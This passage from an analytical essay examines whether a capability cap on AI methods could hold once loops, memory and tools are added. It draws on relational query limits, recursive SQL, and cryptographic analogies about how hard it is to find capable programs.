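Guerzhoy also argues that believing in such a barrier is awkward for anyone who thinks people are physical systems. A physical process on Earth produced human-level language users. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. The argument counts against the claim that no process could feasibly create human-level minds, but it is weaker against the claim about learning from data, because evolution had billions of years and did not work by studying examples of human behaviour.

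### Usefulness and free combination

The two requirements that are hardest to meet together are that the cap holds when loops and tools are added, and that the method is useful for many kinds of work. General work involves repeating a step until a job is done, storing results, and using them to choose the next step. A simple model with a loop and growing memory can run any program, so if any program scores above c, a class that lets people combine these operations freely contains a system that does too.

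That much is a theorem, but the claim that a generally useful system has to allow free combination is an observation that nobody appears to have proved. Some operations, such as linear layers in exact arithmetic, can be combined without limit and never gain power.

Database queries are a more practical example. A basic query selects rows from tables, matches them with other rows and merges the results, and any combination of those steps is another basic query. In 1979, Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no basic query can work out, for every table of direct flights, which cities a traveller can reach with any number of changes. A query can allow for one change, or five, but its author has to fix the maximum in advance.

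Basic queries come closer to meeting the seven requirements than most capped methods do. They are very useful, the proof of their limit needs no unproved assumption, and an inspector can recognise one by reading it. But the task they can't do, tracing a route with any number of changes through a list of flights, is easy for people, and nothing suggests that a dangerous system would have to do it inside a query. Programmers could also get around the limit by running queries in a loop from an ordinary program. In 1999, the designers of SQL, the main database language, removed the limit themselves by adding recursive queries to the standard, because users needed to do such tasks.

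A counterexample to the tension would be a set of operations that does work customers would pay for, but that people could repeat, store, copy and combine without ever exceeding c on a task that matters. The cap would also have to hold when the operations are connected to an ordinary computer. This seems impossible at first, because the computer could run a program that scores above c without using the capped method. A law could forbid the connection, but inspectors would then have to enforce the limit from outside the method.

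The other possibility is a proof about what developers can find. For every encrypted file, there is a short program that prints the key, but nobody can find that program in a reasonable time if the encryption is secure. Similarly, a proof might show that a permitted method gives developers no useful help in finding a program that scores above c. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove something similar about learning from human data, but they had no mathematical description of human behaviour that would rule out shortcuts. Cryptographers rule out many shortcuts by choosing keys at random, but human skills are full of regularities that a learning method can use to find those skills.
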